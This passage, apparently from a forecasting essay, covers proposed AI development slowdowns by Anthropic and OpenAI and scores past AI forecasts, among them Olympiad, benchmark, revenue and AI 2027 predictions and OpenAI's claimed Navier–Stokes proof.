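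Outsiders can't check much of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knew the original starting date, and that its October filing for investors had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The author still believes something moved, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The post also notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, much longer than six weeks.

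Anthropic's other measure is to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law that limits how fast AI can build its successors. Diario TI's Spanish-language report on the essay, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, gives the proposed initial wait as 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work.

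These rules would change the dates by very different amounts. Suppose a milestone is six model generations away and each generation takes 120 days to produce.

| Wait after each generation | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| None | 24 months |
| 14 days | 26 months |
| 60 days | 36 months |
| 90 days | 41 months |

The real delays would be shorter, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Companies may also keep buying chips in the meantime, so the next training run would start late but be larger.

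A company that slows down alone can delay the first AGI only until a competitor builds one. If Anthropic were going to build AGI in June 2028 and OpenAI four months later, a year's delay at Anthropic would postpone the first AGI by only four months. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His extra year or two would therefore probably require China to slow down too, unless export controls on chips or the loss of American models to copy held Chinese companies back.

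Even an agreement between American companies faces obstacles. Competitors who jointly decide to produce less may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of its article. It also reports that President Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down, and that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed with them. Lotz, however, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and describes growing demands for restrictions.

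OpenAI now supports limits in principle. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports Altman's view that the ability to monitor and align models will limit progress in the near term. OpenAI wants to define thresholds partly by perplexity, but Pachocki admits that companies use different test data, so their scores aren't yet comparable.

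The November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial slowdown, so it isn't a prediction of what will happen. Adjusting it for an average chance of delay isn't enough, because fast progress itself makes a slowdown more likely. Both reasons Amodei gave in September were signs of how capable the models had become.

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that research at full speed would reach the milestone in 2027. Suppose also that if research is on course to do so, there is a 50 per cent chance that alarm about it causes a slowdown long enough to push the milestone into 2028, and that if research is going worse, the chance of a slowdown is only 10 per cent. The probability of reaching the milestone in 2027 is then 30 per cent. A forecaster who applied the average chance of a slowdown, 34 per cent, to every case would get about 40 per cent. If 2027 ends without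 such a system, nobody will be able to score the original 60 per cent fairly without working out how much the companies slowed their research.

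## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI yet, but many smaller forecasts about AI can now be checked. They cover test scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries. The oldest predictions gave dates that were far too early, while most of the recent ones gave dates that were too late.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

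In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity, including AI. One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent.

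- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both groups would have scored better by giving a probability of 50 per cent. If AI had failed, they would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007, close to the perfect score of 0. A single question is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill, because a good forecaster who gives 2 per cent to each of 50 unlikely events should expect one of them to happen. Over many questions, forecasters can expect the best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

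Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked five forecasts he had given as ranges while a member of the LEAP panel. Three outcomes fell inside his ranges, and the other two showed much faster progress than he expected. If these were 80 per cent ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would see about 80 per cent of outcomes fall inside them over many forecasts. With only five forecasts, the same forecaster would get three or fewer inside about a quarter of the time.

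Two of Todd's three successes are provisional, because they concern the end of 2026 and he was writing in October. Any review this early is also biased, because it finds underestimates before overestimates. If a forecast says a score will reach 32 per cent by December, it is clearly too low as soon as a model scores far more, but an overestimate can't be confirmed until December.

### Always twenty years away

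The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later reviewed decades of AI predictions and found that people habitually place AGI 15 to 25 years in the future, as Sarma and colleagues note. If this is only a habit, forecasters will keep moving the date later.

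The latest AI Impacts survey put high-level machine intelligence 18 years away, which is within the same window. But the 2016 survey put it 45 years away, and the estimate would not have fallen so far if respondents always said "about twenty." Simon's failure is a good reason to distrust a confident round number, but because he had no series of measurements to extend, it is a weaker reason to dismiss a forecast based on measured trends.

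### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. These included the Olympiad question and three about language models' scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent.

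The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they had not simply underestimated technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

LEAP began three years later, when reasoning models were already on sale, but its members still underestimated the pace of progress. The table shows each group's median forecasts and Todd's forecasts.

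| Question | Forecast | For the end of | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% | 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts: 14%; Todd: 23% | 2026 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3; Todd: 6 | 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion | 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

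Published FrontierMath scores differ because they refer to different problems and dates. The benchmark now has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, and Epoch AI normally tests models only on the private ones. Two Tier 4 problems are public, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 per cent on that tier means 40 correct answers out of 41. Todd's 94 per cent probably refers to the lower tiers. Epoch AI's older *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that the best single run scored 29 per cent and that models had solved 57 per cent of the problems at least once.

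Models passed 32 per cent on the old version of the benchmark, before Epoch corrected it in June 2026, and a year earlier than Todd had forecast. The correction therefore doesn't explain the forecast's error.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard section to reach 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. Todd reports a score of 53 per cent for the end of 2025, which probably comes from another model or a later count. The hard section had only 15 problems, so these scores represent five and eight correct answers.

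The experts were wrong, but a test of 15 problems is a poor measure of how wrong. Their forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two problems. Missing by three problems sounds less serious than being four or five years late, and a reader of the institute's post noted that earlier models had together already solved three of the 15.

The result was closer on the question about METR's time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. (Todd says that models reached three hours in April, perhaps counting from the model's release.) METR's figure exceeded the public's forecast for December and nearly matched the other groups' forecasts, with more than seven months left.

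Todd says he underestimated progress partly because he doubted, in early 2025, that the faster trend would last. He also paid too little attention to small early gains in test scores. Scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, so going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much improvement as going from 10 to 20.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Forecasters often, but not always, underestimated benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews an AI Digest survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

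| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate, though one was too high. Yet participants who expected HLMI after 2030 did as well as, or slightly better than, those who expected it sooner. Someone can predict rapidly rising scores and still think AGI is decades away if they doubt that the benchmarks measure the abilities AGI would require.

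Even this group underestimated revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would still have produced only $19.2 billion. Even *AI 2027*, which described unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

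Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The revenue figures are consistent with this, since $100 billion is about a third of 1 per cent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. It was also an easy forecast. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters beat neither a rule that always predicts no change nor one that extends the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual ones but still didn't beat the trend rule.

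### Which group came closest

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The tournament's results on AI questions fit his ranking of experts above superforecasters, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the public.

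Superforecasters remain good at other subjects. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 superforecasters scored 80.3 on questions from prediction markets, against 75.8 for the best AI system, on a scale where coin-flipping scores 50. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison. Superforecasters may have changed their view of AI since 2022, because in LEAP's spring survey they expected longer time horizons than the experts did.

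AI company leaders' boldest forecasts have failed. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the following year, or within two years. No such system existed by the end of 2025, or by April 2026, when the two years ended. Dario Amodei's mention of 2026 is harder to count as a failure because he hedged it.

Todd suggests that anything leaders expect in six months will happen in six to 18 months. Tripling Musk's 20 months, to match the upper end of that range, gives April 2029. But Todd's rule describes short-range claims over a year and a half, and nobody has tested it on AGI.

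### How fast events have followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, according to its authors. They first put real progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, based on the scenario's predictions for 2025. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90 per cent.

The scenario was published in April 2025 and has superintelligence arriving by early 2028, about 33 months later. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would take 51 months and arrive in July 2029. At 70 per cent it would arrive in March 2029, and at 90 per cent in May 2028.

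If both grades describe average progress since April 2025, the second implies that progress sped up considerably during 2026. Nine months at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, followed by seven at its full pace, average 80 per cent, the middle of the new range. Progress in 2026 would have roughly matched a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. The calculation is rough, because the authors chose the measures themselves and the grades cover only the early part of the scenario. Its most dramatic predictions, about AI that takes over research, were for dates that had not yet arrived.

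### A mathematical problem, 28 years early

The largest apparent miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a leading open mathematical problem in about 2054. The examples included the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million award.

On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with some quantity in the flow becoming infinite in a finite time. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the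 problems for about 88 hours. The prize organisers state the Navier–Stokes problem in four versions, and OpenAI says it proved the two in which smoothness fails.

OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, though a different one from the paper's, and that OpenAI accepts it may have two proofs. As of early November, the computer-checked proof was probably sound, but mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument. Todd says full validation could take several years.

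Credit for the discovery is also disputed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, with extensive help from AI. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute affects how much of the discovery can be credited to AI alone, but it gives little support to the 2054 forecast, because the pair also relied heavily on AI.

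The forecast may turn out wrong even if the Navier–Stokes proof is wrong too. In October OpenAI released 372 groups of results after giving a model about 4,000 problems, or about one group for every 11 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Mathematicians still have to assess the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who regards as unverified any claim that a single agent solved problems from one prompt until outsiders can repeat the work with the model.

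Other forecasters were closer than the surveyed researchers, but few expected anything this soon. LEAP's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between test problems with known answers and research that needs new ideas.

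### From benchmark errors to a date for AGI

In mathematics, the gap between test scores and real research turned out to be small. Models mastered FrontierMath's hardest tier in the same month that OpenAI announced its proof, so people were wrong to dismiss the test scores. AI research has gone differently. Agents did all the engineering for two papers but failed to satisfy the original authors. Epoch warns that RE-Bench's tasks are much tidier than real AI research, so a score above the human expert's doesn't mean that AI can do that research.

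How far the recent surprises should move an AGI date depends on whether the skills that benchmarks don't measure will also improve faster than expected. If a forecaster at the end of 2026 expects AI to need four years to master the skills that benchmarks measure and six more to master the rest, the forecast is 2036. If benchmark progress turns out to be twice as fast as expected, the date becomes 2034. The forecaster should move it to 2031 only if they think the other skills will also improve twice as fast.

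The successes and failures are also too closely related to count separately. A better model raises scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, and probably revenue as well. If *n* forecasting errors have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth about this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8 between them, five errors provide as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred provide only as much as 1.25. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind therefore gives almost no further evidence of who is well calibrated about AI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy also had no significant correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks, so it isn't a guide to whose view of the distant future to trust.

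One of the tournament's remaining questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 1.09 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91), and it will be almost as hard as it is now to tell which group forecasts better.
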